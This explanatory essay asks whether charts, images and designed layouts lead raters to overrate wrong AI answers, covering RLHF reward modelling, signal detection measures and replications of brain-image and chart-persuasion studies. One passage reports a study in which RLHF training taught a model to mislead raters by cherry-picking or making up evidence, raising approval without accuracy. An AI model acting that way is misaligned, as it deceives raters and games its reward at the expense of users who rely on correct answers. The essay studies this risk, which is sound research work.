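# Do polished visuals make raters overrate the correctness of AI answers?

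## What overrating means and how ratings train AI models

AI chatbots once answered almost entirely in text. Many now add charts, diagrams and generated images, and some reply with a whole designed web page, like the Google Research system in *Generative UI* (2026), by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues. People rate these answers, either as paid work or during ordinary use, and developers use the ratings to rank AI systems and train new ones. If an attractive presentation leads raters to accept wrong answers as right, systems trained on their ratings may produce answers that look good at the expense of accuracy.

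Visual polish means the visible features of an answer that can change without changing its claims, such as charts, images, layout, colour, bold text and headings. The answer's substance is its claims, including any in its charts. Overrating means that raters judge a larger share of wrong answers correct when only the presentation changes.

Suppose someone asks an AI system how long $1,000 takes to double in an account that pays 5% a year, with the interest left in. The right answer is a little over 14 years, because the interest itself earns interest. One version of the reply is plain text that gives the answer as 20 years, reasoning that the account earns $50 a year. The other is a web page with "20 years" in large type above a line chart that climbs by $50 a year from $1,000 to $2,000. Both versions contain the same mistake. If 40 in 100 raters accept the plain version and 60 in 100 accept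 the page, the difference of 20 is overrating. Two versions like these, which differ in only one respect, are called a matched pair.

### From a choice to a trained model

Developers usually train models on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects people's preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model to score higher on the reward model.

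Training from ratings starts with a rater, who sees a question and two answers and picks one. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and a collection of such records is called preference data. The records don't include the rater's reason, so a choice of the savings page looks the same whether the rater liked the chart, found the page quicker to read or believed the sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth, partly because a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

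A reward model is a second AI model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the chance that raters choose A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and about 88% if A scores 2 points higher. Fitting adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the records. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if raters pick polished answers more often than plain ones of the same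 quality, polished answers get higher scores.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this kind of tilt in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several well-known reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Taken alone, that percentage corresponds to a score lead of about 0.64. The substance of the paired answers was not held constant, so formatted answers may have earned part of the lead by being more complete or better organised, but the reward model learns the lead whatever its cause.

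Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share. Random mistakes cancel out as the data grow, because some favour answer A and others favour B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a persistent shift in one direction survives averaging, even when every rater works independently. They write about stress among paid raters, for which they offer a hypothesis but no data, but the same reasoning would also apply to a shared liking for charts.

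In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step that has an exact solution. Training multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

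$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly the developer optimizes for reward. Suppose a starting model gives polished answers half the time, and a reward model scores them 0.64 higher than plain answers, with no other differences in score. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives polished answers about 65% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose them. The share rises to 87% at $\beta = 3$ and 96% at $\beta = 5$, well above the raters' rate.

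More polish does not have to mean more errors, though, and the same mathematics shows when it would. Shapira and colleagues prove that under a weak push, the share of answers with any given trait changes by roughly $\beta$ times the covariance between that trait and the reward, taken across the starting model's answers. Let the trait be "wrong", and suppose for simplicity that the reward is $a$ points for a correct answer plus $b$ points for a polished one. The covariance is then

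$$\text{Cov}(\text{wrong}, r) = b\,\text{Cov}(\text{wrong}, \text{polished}) - a\,\text{Var}(\text{wrong})$$

If polished and plain answers are initially equally accurate, the first term is zero, and training makes the model's answers both more polished and more accurate. Training increases wrong answers only if polished answers are wrong more often than plain ones, and by enough for $b$ to outweigh $a$. This is quite possible when the model lacks the figures a chart needs and invents them. Polish could also reduce $a$. If it makes it harder for raters to tell right from wrong, their choices carry less information about correctness, and training improves accuracy less than it could have.

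The best-known test of the whole process, from ratings to training to new answers, used only text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One of their reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two systems' answers. After training, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters with three minutes per question accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones. The trained model cherry-picked or made up evidence, so the substance of its answers changed too, and the higher approval isn't overrating in the strict sense. The study does show that training on ordinary votes can raise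 approval without raising accuracy.

Ratings are also only one signal in current training. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a model for passing an automatic check, a method that Lambert describes as the newest kind of training done after the initial language model is built. Layout doesn't affect whether code passes a unit test, so the concern applies mostly to questions that have no such check. For those questions, developers still rely on human opinion or on an automated judge, an AI model that scores or compares other models' answers.

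### Preference, ease and correctness

A rater looking at the two savings answers could be asked which one they prefer, which is easier to follow, or which is correct. Their responses to these questions can differ without being inconsistent. For example, a careful rater might prefer the page and find it easier to follow, but mark both versions wrong.

Most preference data come from asking raters which answer they prefer. In Leviathan and colleagues' study, for instance, raters chose between "left preferred", "neutral" and "right preferred". Such a choice reflects many things besides accuracy. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), people preferred AI-made interfaces to chat text mainly because of their emotional appeal and interactive functions. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often only the better of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong.

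People can have good reasons to prefer a clear chart, for example if they have to explain compound interest to a class. Designed pages can therefore win often without raters overrating their correctness. Corrections such as style control, which estimates how formatting and length are associated with votes and removes that from a ranking, still leave a measure of preference rather than correctness. To find overrating, a researcher has to ask raters whether an answer is correct, know independently whether it is, and change only the presentation.

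Question two matters because a chart that makes an answer easier to follow may help the rater find a mistake, or it may make the rater more likely to accept it. A researcher cannot tell from a clarity rating which of these happened.

### Discrimination, acceptance threshold and false trust

When raters do judge correctness, they can go wrong in two distinct ways. They may be poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is a failure of discrimination. Or they may be too ready to call any answer correct, which is a low acceptance threshold. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with tasks such as spotting faint signals in noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI system: accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. With $H$ for the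 share of correct answers accepted and $F$ for the share of wrong ones accepted, the standard measures, which appear in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, the rater's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It is zero if the rater accepts both equally often. The second, $c$, is the rater's threshold for accepting an answer, and it is negative for a lenient rater.

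A third quantity is false trust, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) define in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct.

The following figures are invented. Raters see 100 correct and 100 wrong answers in a plain version, a polished version, and a version with a helpful chart.

| Presentation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
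|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 80 | 40 | 33% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Polished | 88 | 60 | 41% | 0.92 | −0.71 |
| Helpful chart | 88 | 25 | 22% | 1.85 | −0.25 |

With plain text, raters accept 120 answers, of which 40 are wrong, so false trust is 33%. With polished visuals, they accept 148, of which 60 are wrong, and false trust rises to about 41%. Raters become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination, or d′), but the larger change is that they accept answers more readily (a lower threshold). If d′ had stayed at 1.10 while the threshold dropped to −0.71, raters would have accepted about 57 wrong answers, so leniency accounts for about 17 of the 20 extra mistakes.

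The helpful chart raises acceptance of correct answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones, while the threshold hardly moves. In the savings case, it might show each year's interest as a bar. Every bar in the wrong answer would stand at $50, although 5% of the $1,950 in the account after 19 years is $97.50. A rater who sees the level bars has a chance to notice the error. Raters accept 88 correct answers with either this chart or the decorative one, so an experiment that includes no wrong answers cannot distinguish the two.

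False trust also has a weakness, because it depends on how many of the AI system's answers are wrong. If the system were right nine times in ten, the same raters would show false trust of about 5% with plain text and 7% with polish. Overrating would not change, since polish would still raise acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 60%.

Acceptance of wrong answers and false trust can even move in opposite directions. Palod and colleagues gave participants difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with an AI model's answers, half of them wrong, and varied the written explanation. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. They accepted more wrong answers, yet false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, because acceptance of correct answers rose by more. The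 paper's summary describes such explanations as persuasive but not informative, which fits these figures badly because d′ rose from about 0.16 to 0.44. There were only 25 people in each condition, and a four-point difference in the acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer had the same pattern of effects as the helpful chart, with people accepting 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones.

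A lower threshold for accepting AI advice can sometimes improve decisions. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions, in tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI system's advice, they switched to it in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. These rates imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strict threshold. The systems were right 77% of the time overall, so these people would have done better by accepting the advice more often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

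### Four routes from a visual to a belief

One possible reason a chart would make people more inclined to believe a calculation is that it makes the answer easier to process. People tend to judge a statement as more likely to be true when it is easy to read and understand, and good layout makes it easier. The savings page shows "20 years" where the eye lands first, which gives the reader little reason to slow down.

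Visuals can also work as signs of expertise or effort. A chart resembles what a bank or a scientific journal would publish. Bharadwaj and colleagues make a similar point about technical jargon, which can give a superficial impression of expertise without making an answer more useful. With human authors, effort is often a reasonable sign of care, since someone who spent an afternoon on a chart has probably looked at the numbers. Apparent effort is a much weaker sign of care with an AI system. Leviathan and colleagues' system often needed a minute or two to make a page, while the web developers they hired took three to five hours.

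The halo effect is the tendency for overall liking to influence judgments of particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed students a filmed interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version also found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, and they were largely unaware that their liking had influenced them. A rater who likes a page might similarly mark its arithmetic generously, but this needs its own test because judging whether a claim is true is different from judging a person's accent.

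The last way visuals can change a rater's judgment is by adding real information. A chart can show a trend, a scale or an inconsistency that is hard to see in a paragraph, and a good rater should then change their belief. Information that bears on the claim should improve discrimination between right and wrong answers. Ease, apparent expertise and the halo effect come from the presentation, which is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so they should mainly lower the acceptance threshold. They can also reduce discrimination, because a reader who feels that everything is clear may stop checking.

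## Experiments on brain images beside scientific text

Long before people rated chatbots, psychologists were using brain scans to test whether a picture can make a weak argument seem more authoritative. Coloured brain scans suit this test because they look like the work of experts with expensive equipment. The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, and published images usually highlight the active areas in colour.

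McCabe and Castel (2008) described the three experiments that started the debate in *Seeing is believing*. In the first, 156 students each read three articles of about 300 words on invented brain-imaging studies. Every article drew a conclusion that its data did not support. One reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves maths skills. This doesn't follow, because many unrelated activities can involve the same part of the brain. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture, with pairings that varied between students. The students rated the statement "The scientific reasoning in the article made sense" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

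Students rated the reasoning highest when the text came with a brain image. McCabe and Castel plot the mean ratings without giving the numbers, but their test statistics imply a lead of about 0.15 points over both the bar chart and the plain text. The bar chart, which is much closer to what AI systems attach to their answers, did not raise ratings of the reasoning. It did raise ratings of the writing, which students scored at 2.90 with a bar chart, 2.92 with a brain image and 2.77 with neither.

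Brain images are also more intricate than bar charts, and students might have been responding to that. McCabe and Castel tested this by giving 128 students two of the same articles, one with a brain image and the other with a topographical map, a colourful diagram of brain activity that few people would recognise as a brain. Ratings were again higher with the brain image, by 0.20 standard deviations. This is the weakest of the three results, and it passes the usual 5% significance threshold only on a one-sided test.

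For the third experiment, McCabe and Castel used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which contained no errors of reasoning. Half of the 108 students saw it with a brain image and half with no picture. This time the students rated whether they agreed "that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector". Agreement was 0.26 points higher with the image, or 0.40 standard deviations, the largest effect of the three experiments. McCabe and Castel also gave half the students an extra paragraph in which a researcher criticised the lie-detector claim. The criticism lowered the students' rating of the headline from 2.41 to 2.07 but had no clear effect on their agreement with the conclusion.

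### Why the finding spread

The idea that brain images sway readers was popular before anyone had tested it. *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) lists more than a dozen authors who had called brain scans seductive, dazzling or alluring. Psychologists complained that colourful brain pictures won journal space and research money, and legal scholars worried that they would influence jurors. McCabe and Castel then provided an experiment that these critics could cite.

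*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports that by late 2012 other researchers were citing McCabe and Castel's study nearly 40 times a year. Many of them overstated its findings. One author wrote in a medical journal that brain images "can be extremely misleading", and an education journal published the claim that they make educators and scientists more likely to believe a statement. McCabe and Castel had tested only students, and had themselves described the effects as small to medium.

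### The replications

Michael and colleagues had hoped to build on the effect but had trouble producing it, so they set out to measure it more carefully. They chose the BBC article because it had given the largest effect and because half its readers had seen no picture. Their ten experiments had 1,971 participants, including online workers, undergraduates, high-school students and members of the public. Five experiments used the article alone. The other five included the critical paragraph because McCabe and Castel's raw data showed a stronger image effect with it, the opposite of what one would expect if criticism makes readers more wary.

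When the new results are combined with the original ones, a brain image raises agreement by an estimated 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. A rise of that size would result if the image moved 7 readers in 100 up one step and didn't affect the rest. The original estimate was nearly four times as large. Without the original data, the ten new experiments average about 0.03 points when weighted by their precision. The largest single effect, 0.32 points, came from a group of 68 people, while the largest group, 529 psychology students, showed a difference of 0.04.

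This rules out claims of a large effect, but not a small one. The top of the interval, 0.14 points, is still about half the effect McCabe and Castel found. A difference that size would hardly matter in a courtroom or a newspaper, but it could matter more in preference data, because training can amplify a bias that raters share.

Other teams also found no effect. Gruber and Dickerson (2012), in *Persuasive images in popular science*, gave 183 undergraduates one of four versions of a news article and varied only the image, using a brain scan, artistic pictures and science-fiction pictures among others. They found no significant differences in how readers evaluated the article. With around 46 readers per version, they would probably have missed an effect as small as McCabe and Castel's, so this is fairly weak evidence. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, ran four experiments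 modelled on the early work, including some direct repeats, and found no bias in any of them.

Hook and Farah's three experiments, with 988 participants, are more informative because they measured several things at once. In the first, people read short invented research summaries with a brain scan, a photograph or a bar chart. The second and third used real news stories about subjects such as food cravings and bullying.

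| Mean rating | Brain scan | Photograph | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, reasoning made sense (0–100) | 77.6 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Experiment 1, interesting (0–100) | 78.1 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| Experiment 1, worthy of funding (0–100) | 53.7 | 46.0 | 40.8 |
| Experiment 2, agree with conclusion (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.80 | not used |
| Experiment 3, agree with conclusion (1–5) | 3.72 | 3.74 | 3.67 |

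In the first experiment, the scan made research seem more interesting than either alternative, and more deserving of money than the bar chart. Ratings of the reasoning did not differ significantly, but the differences weren't tiny, and with only about 60 people per picture the experiment could not have ruled out an effect of the original size. The third experiment, with about 200 people per picture, is much stronger evidence. Its figures make it unlikely that the scan beat the photograph by more than about 0.11 points on the five-point scale. Interest did not differ significantly in the two larger experiments, so the scan's advantage in the first may have been chance.

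However, all of Hook and Farah's participants saw a picture with the text, so the study could not detect an effect that the scan, photograph and bar chart shared equally. It shows that brain scans raise agreement no more than other pictures do. Michael and colleagues' ten experiments are still the best evidence for the comparison with plain text.

Psychology teachers now use the episode to teach why findings need repeating. Lumen Learning's textbook unit *The Replication Crisis* describes McCabe and Castel's first experiment, has students predict the result, and then reports that the result has not replicated well.

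### Whether the pictures carried the same information

The brain image in McCabe and Castel's television article showed more than the bar chart did, although they called their images, maps and bar charts "informationally equivalent", meaning that readers could infer the same facts from each. The bar chart gave only the total activation in the temporal lobe for each activity. The brain image also showed where in the lobe the activity was and what shape it took, and the patches for television and arithmetic looked alike. The article's argument depended on the two activities using the brain in similar ways. Matching patches are better evidence of that than two bars of similar height, so a reader who gave the article a higher rating may have been responding to evidence.

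This is a good objection to the comparison with the bar chart, and a weaker one to the comparison with plain text, which described the similarity without showing it. But students were rating the reasoning behind the claim that television improves arithmetic, and the patches are no reason to believe that claim, however closely they match. The extra detail supports a premise, but the inference from it is still bad.

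In the second experiment, the topographical map also showed where activity was, but more coarsely, because such maps come from widely spaced sensors on the scalp. The difference in information was therefore smaller. The effect was smaller too, but the evidence for it is too weak to conclude much from that. The objection is weakest for the BBC article, because the text already described the research, and one picture of an active frontal lobe gives a reader almost no information about how reliably brain scans can distinguish lies from truth. A rise in agreement there would be hard to defend as a response to evidence, but that effect nearly vanished when Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment.

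The same objection applies to a result from Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*. They gave 73 students a short account of an assault trial in which a neurologist testified that the defendant had frontal-lobe damage. Some students saw a scan of his brain beside a normal one, and others saw a bar chart of the two brains' activity. The picture made no difference to the verdict or to how much punishment students wanted, but those who saw the scan thought him likelier to reoffend, rating the chance at 6.24 out of 7 against 5.44 for the bar chart. The scan showed a large dark area where the normal brain had none, which suggests lasting physical damage, while low activity on a chart could be temporary. It is reasonable to expect more trouble from a man with permanent damage. To call such a difference a mistake, a researcher has to show that the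 pictures give readers the same grounds for belief.

### Neuroscience wording without pictures

Authors often cite McCabe and Castel together with Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), whose paper *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* gave the supposed effect its name. Weisberg's team used no pictures, but the two studies are easily confused. In their summary of the research, Baker and colleagues wrongly describe Weisberg's materials as including brain images.

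Weisberg's participants read about well-established psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Half the explanations included a sentence or phrase of irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans implicate "frontal lobe brain circuitry". This addition made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts. All three groups still rated good explanations above circular ones.

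Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and pooled their results with the original. Neuroscience wording raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. That is 6.7% of the scale's length, compared with 2.4% for brain images. The persistence of the wording effect is evidence against the idea that the picture effect faded because the public had become wary of neuroscience.

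Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, tested wording and pictures together. Ninety-one students read 18 explanations, some plain, some with a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience, and some with that sentence and a colour brain image below it. The sentence raised ratings, but adding the image did not raise them more. In later experiments, irrelevant neuroscience also raised ratings more than irrelevant material from other prestigious sciences, such as physics or chemistry, which suggests that readers were not simply reacting to a general air of expertise. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suspect that people regard the brain as the proper explanation for anything mental. If so, the effect may have little bearing on answers about other subjects.

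Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also noticed a flaw in Weisberg's materials. Weisberg's team had inserted the neuroscience into the middle of the explanation, which broke up the sentence and made its circularity harder to spot. When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the addition to the end, ratings rose for good and circular explanations alike. This looks more like readers becoming more lenient than losing their ability to tell the two apart. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, also put the neuroscience in a separate sentence for their online study of 430 participants. It raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise, and they found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. The position of superfluous material may therefore matter, since it can make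 readers more lenient even when it is separate from the argument, but may also hide flaws when it interrupts the argument.

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on wording and pictures, which found that neuroscience had a small but reliable effect on lay readers. Brain images alone had a weaker effect than wording. In experiments where each person saw only one version, and with outliers removed, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or felt understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but raised agreement with the material by only 0.09.

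### From rating articles to rating answers

People who compare AI answers usually see two at once, whereas readers in most of the failed replications saw one article in one version. This difference may be important. After four null results, Schweitzer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in which the same people judged material with and without a brain image, and found a bias. It was about half a standard deviation when the brain image came after the comparison version, and absent when the brain image came first. The researchers had chosen conditions favourable to a bias, with weak arguments, a realistic three-dimensional image and no neuroscience in the text. McCabe and Castel also showed each student more than one kind of picture in their first two experiments, which may be part of why they found an effect.

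Comparison alone is not enough to produce the bias, though, since Fernandez-Duque's students also saw every condition and the pictures did not affect their ratings. Michael and colleagues suggest that such results may be reconciled if a picture adds little once neuroscience wording has already swayed the reader. Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017) reviewed the field in *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias* and likewise concluded that the bias appears only in certain circumstances. A side-by-side vote between an illustrated AI answer and a plain one could be such a circumstance, but experiments on brain images alone can't show whether it is.

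These experiments also don't measure overrating as it applies to AI answers. McCabe and Castel's first experiment comes closest, because all its articles were flawed and their text stayed the same. But a rise of 0.15 points in the average rating doesn't show how many more readers accepted a bad argument. Some may have moved from "disagree" to "agree", and others only from "agree" to "strongly agree". Without sound articles for comparison, the experiment also can't show whether the image made students more lenient in general or worse at noticing errors. McCabe and Castel took the effect to be general because it also appeared with the sound BBC article, but they had changed the question and the comparison as well as the article. Hook and Farah had the opposite gap, since none of their texts contained reasoning errors.

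Finally, most people cannot read an fMRI scan. Michael and colleagues speculate that, to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are, a scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot, and so may not make the text feel any easier to understand. By contrast, nearly anyone can follow a line chart of a savings account, even when the numbers behind it are wrong.

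## Experiments on charts, photographs and chart design

In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University published *Blinded with science*, a set of experiments on simple charts. Tal described them in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first experiment, 61 online workers read a paragraph about an invented drug for the common cold. According to the paragraph, the maker's trials had found "a drop of forty percent (from eighty seven to forty seven percent)" in how often people caught a cold. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers.

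Of the participants who saw the chart, 97% (28 of 29) said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% (21 of 31) of those who didn't see it. The average rating of the drug's effectiveness was also higher with the chart, at 6.83 versus 6.12 on a nine-point scale. Because the groups were small, the 95% interval for the 29-point gap is wide, running from about 10 points to about 47.

Tal and Wansink repeated the experiment with 56 Cornell students, who rated the drug at 5.75 with a chart and 4.66 without. Both groups reported the size of the reduction about equally well afterwards, which Tal takes as evidence that the chart had not simply helped people understand or remember the text. The chart also had more effect on students who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science". Tal's explanation is that people learn at primary school to associate graphs with science, and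 so believe a claim more readily when it comes with a graph. In a third experiment, 57 shoppers estimated how long an anti-inflammatory drug would work. Those who saw its chemical formula said about six hours, and the others about four.

### Whether the chart persuaded or explained

The people who said after seeing the chart that the drug would reduce illness gave the answer the evidence supports, since the paragraph described a trial in which illness fell by almost half. Those who said no may have distrusted the company, or they may have misread the sentence, which is easy to do. A fall from 87% to 47% is a drop of 40 percentage points but a relative drop of 46%, and "a drop of forty percent" could refer to either kind of change. Two bars, one a little over half the height of the other, make the size of the change clear.

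Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, tested this rival explanation in four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 participants in all. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand how well the drug worked, though the effect was probably very small. In the four experiments combined, the chart contributed clearly more to understanding than to persuasion.

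This counts against the original finding, since the replications had about ten times as many participants as Tal and Wansink's first experiment. But it only partly supports the rival explanation. A very small gain in understanding could hardly have raised acceptance from 68% to 97%. That gap amounts to only nine people, so chance more likely explains much of it. Tal's evidence about recall doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can remember two figures without grasping how far apart they are, and 56 students are too few to reveal a small difference in understanding.

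The reputation of the paper's second author, Wansink, has also hurt its standing. Journals have retracted several of his other papers over problems such as duplicated material and unreliable data. *Blinded with science* had not been retracted as of March 2018, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018). Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and got the same results. Showing whether the effect is real would take new participants, because a reanalysis can only catch errors in how the existing data were analysed. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's work as the only replication and records it as failed.

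One of the replies published with Tal's article shows how easily redrawing a chart can change its substance. Its writer, who designs courtroom graphics, thought the original chart was poor and redrew it to count the people who stayed healthy. With the same trial data, the new chart shows a rise from 13% to 53%, which the designer proposed to describe as "300% healthier". The arithmetic is sound, but this is a much more impressive claim than "40% less sick". A reader who found the drug more convincing after seeing the new chart would be responding to a different claim, not just a different presentation.

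### Graphs that correct false beliefs

*The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2017) reports three experiments on political facts that many people get wrong. In each experiment, some participants saw an accurate line graph and others did not. Some also wrote about a value that mattered to them, an exercise meant to make unwelcome facts less threatening. The figures below exclude the people who did this exercise.

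The first experiment, part of a US election survey in October 2008, asked participants whether insurgent attacks in Iraq had risen or fallen after the United States sent more troops. Attacks had fallen sharply. Among people who wanted the troops withdrawn, 56% of those who saw no graph said attacks had increased or stayed the same, compared with 33% of those who saw a graph of the decline. The second experiment concerned American jobs, which had grown from 129.3 million to 130.3 million during 2010. The people most inclined to doubt this disapproved of President Obama's economic record and considered the economy the country's most important issue. Without a graph, 93% of them said the number of jobs had fallen or not changed. Judging by Nyhan and Reifler's figures, the graph cut this to roughly a fifth.

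In these two experiments, participants saw either a graph or no information about the outcome, so a sentence might have worked as well as the graph. The third experiment tested this by giving some participants a paragraph instead. Its participants were about 350 Republicans, and its subject was the rise in global temperature. Among those who did not identify strongly with their party, 49% of the people who saw neither graph nor paragraph said that temperatures had fallen or stayed level over the past thirty years, compared with 10% of those who saw the graph. Among strong Republicans, the shares were 35% and 12%. The paragraph had no significant effect on either group, even though people spent as long reading it as others spent on the graph.

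Part of the graph's advantage may have come from extra evidence. It plotted four separate climate records from 1940 to 2010, so readers could see that the records agreed. The graph was also much better at changing beliefs about the quantity it showed than broader beliefs. When Nyhan and Reifler asked whether global warming was just an unproven theory, the graph had no measurable advantage over the paragraph.

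The effects are large, and they are good evidence that a graph can change what people believe. But every graph in these experiments was accurate, so participants who moved towards what the graph showed also moved towards the truth. A misleading graph, such as the line chart on the savings page, might have moved them just as far in the wrong direction. Because the experiments didn't include one, they can't show whether graphs made participants better at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to accept claims.

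### Photographs that prove nothing

Psychologists call a picture nonprobative when it gives no evidence for or against the claim beside it, as with a photograph of a turtle next to an answer about turtles. In 2012 Newman and colleagues reported that nonprobative pictures make people more likely to believe claims they are unsure about, a finding known as the truthiness effect. *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Newman's team in which people rated the statement "turtles are deaf" as truer when it appeared with a picture of a turtle. The usual explanation is that a related picture makes the statement easier to process.

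The turtle picture is closer to visual polish than anything in the brain-image experiments. It adds no information, since it would look the same whether turtles heard well or poorly.

Whitehead and colleagues expected the effect might cause problems for public health campaigns, which often illustrate the myth they are trying to correct. The World Health Organization, for instance, put a drawing of a bleach container beside the statement that drinking bleach does not cure coronavirus. In the first of their six experiments, 227 people rated 30 common misconceptions about science and 20 true claims from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They then read a correction of each misconception, such as "Encephalitis is a condition that involves an inflammation of the brain, not the liver". Some corrections had no picture, some had a picture of the mistaken idea (a liver), and some had that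 picture with a red X. Everyone then rated the claims again.

The picture of the liver made no difference to the correction, though it should have weakened it if pictures make whatever they depict seem truer. The red X made no difference either. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. In the other five experiments, Whitehead and colleagues tried pictures of the right answer, green ticks, delays of up to two weeks and claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The corrections worked well every time, and the pictures never made them more or less effective.

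Unlike the people in the turtle experiment, these participants had just read the right answer. A picture seems to matter when the reader has little other information. The first experiment showed no effect even though each participant saw some corrections with pictures and some without, and so could compare them. A rater who has looked up the answer to a question is in much the same position as Whitehead's participants, while one who judges an unfamiliar claim by feel is closer to the people guessing about turtles.

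### AI-made images beside headlines

Some pictures seem to be evidence for the claim they accompany. A headline about a flood, for example, might appear with a general picture of rain clouds or with what looks like a photograph of the flooded street. Until recently, such a photograph would have been good evidence that the flood had happened, but an image generator can now make one for a flood that never took place. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) examined how such images relate to belief, using an experiment with a preregistered analysis.

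The 212 participants saw 40 headlines with pictures. Twenty were false headlines that the researchers had written to fit AI-generated images, and twenty were true headlines with real photographs. Participants first rated how realistic and how surprising each picture was, and how much evidence it gave for the headline. They then saw the same pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10. For false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence. How surprising the image was made no difference.

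These are associations between one person's ratings, and they could run in either direction. Someone who already finds a headline plausible may rate its picture more favorably. Guo and colleagues also showed every headline with a picture, so their experiment cannot show that adding an image raises belief. They paired AI images only with false headlines and real photographs only with true ones, so the pairs differed in much more than presentation. Even if the images did cause the extra belief, the effect would be different from truthiness, because a fake photograph of a flooded street adds a false claim and so counts as substance rather than presentation.

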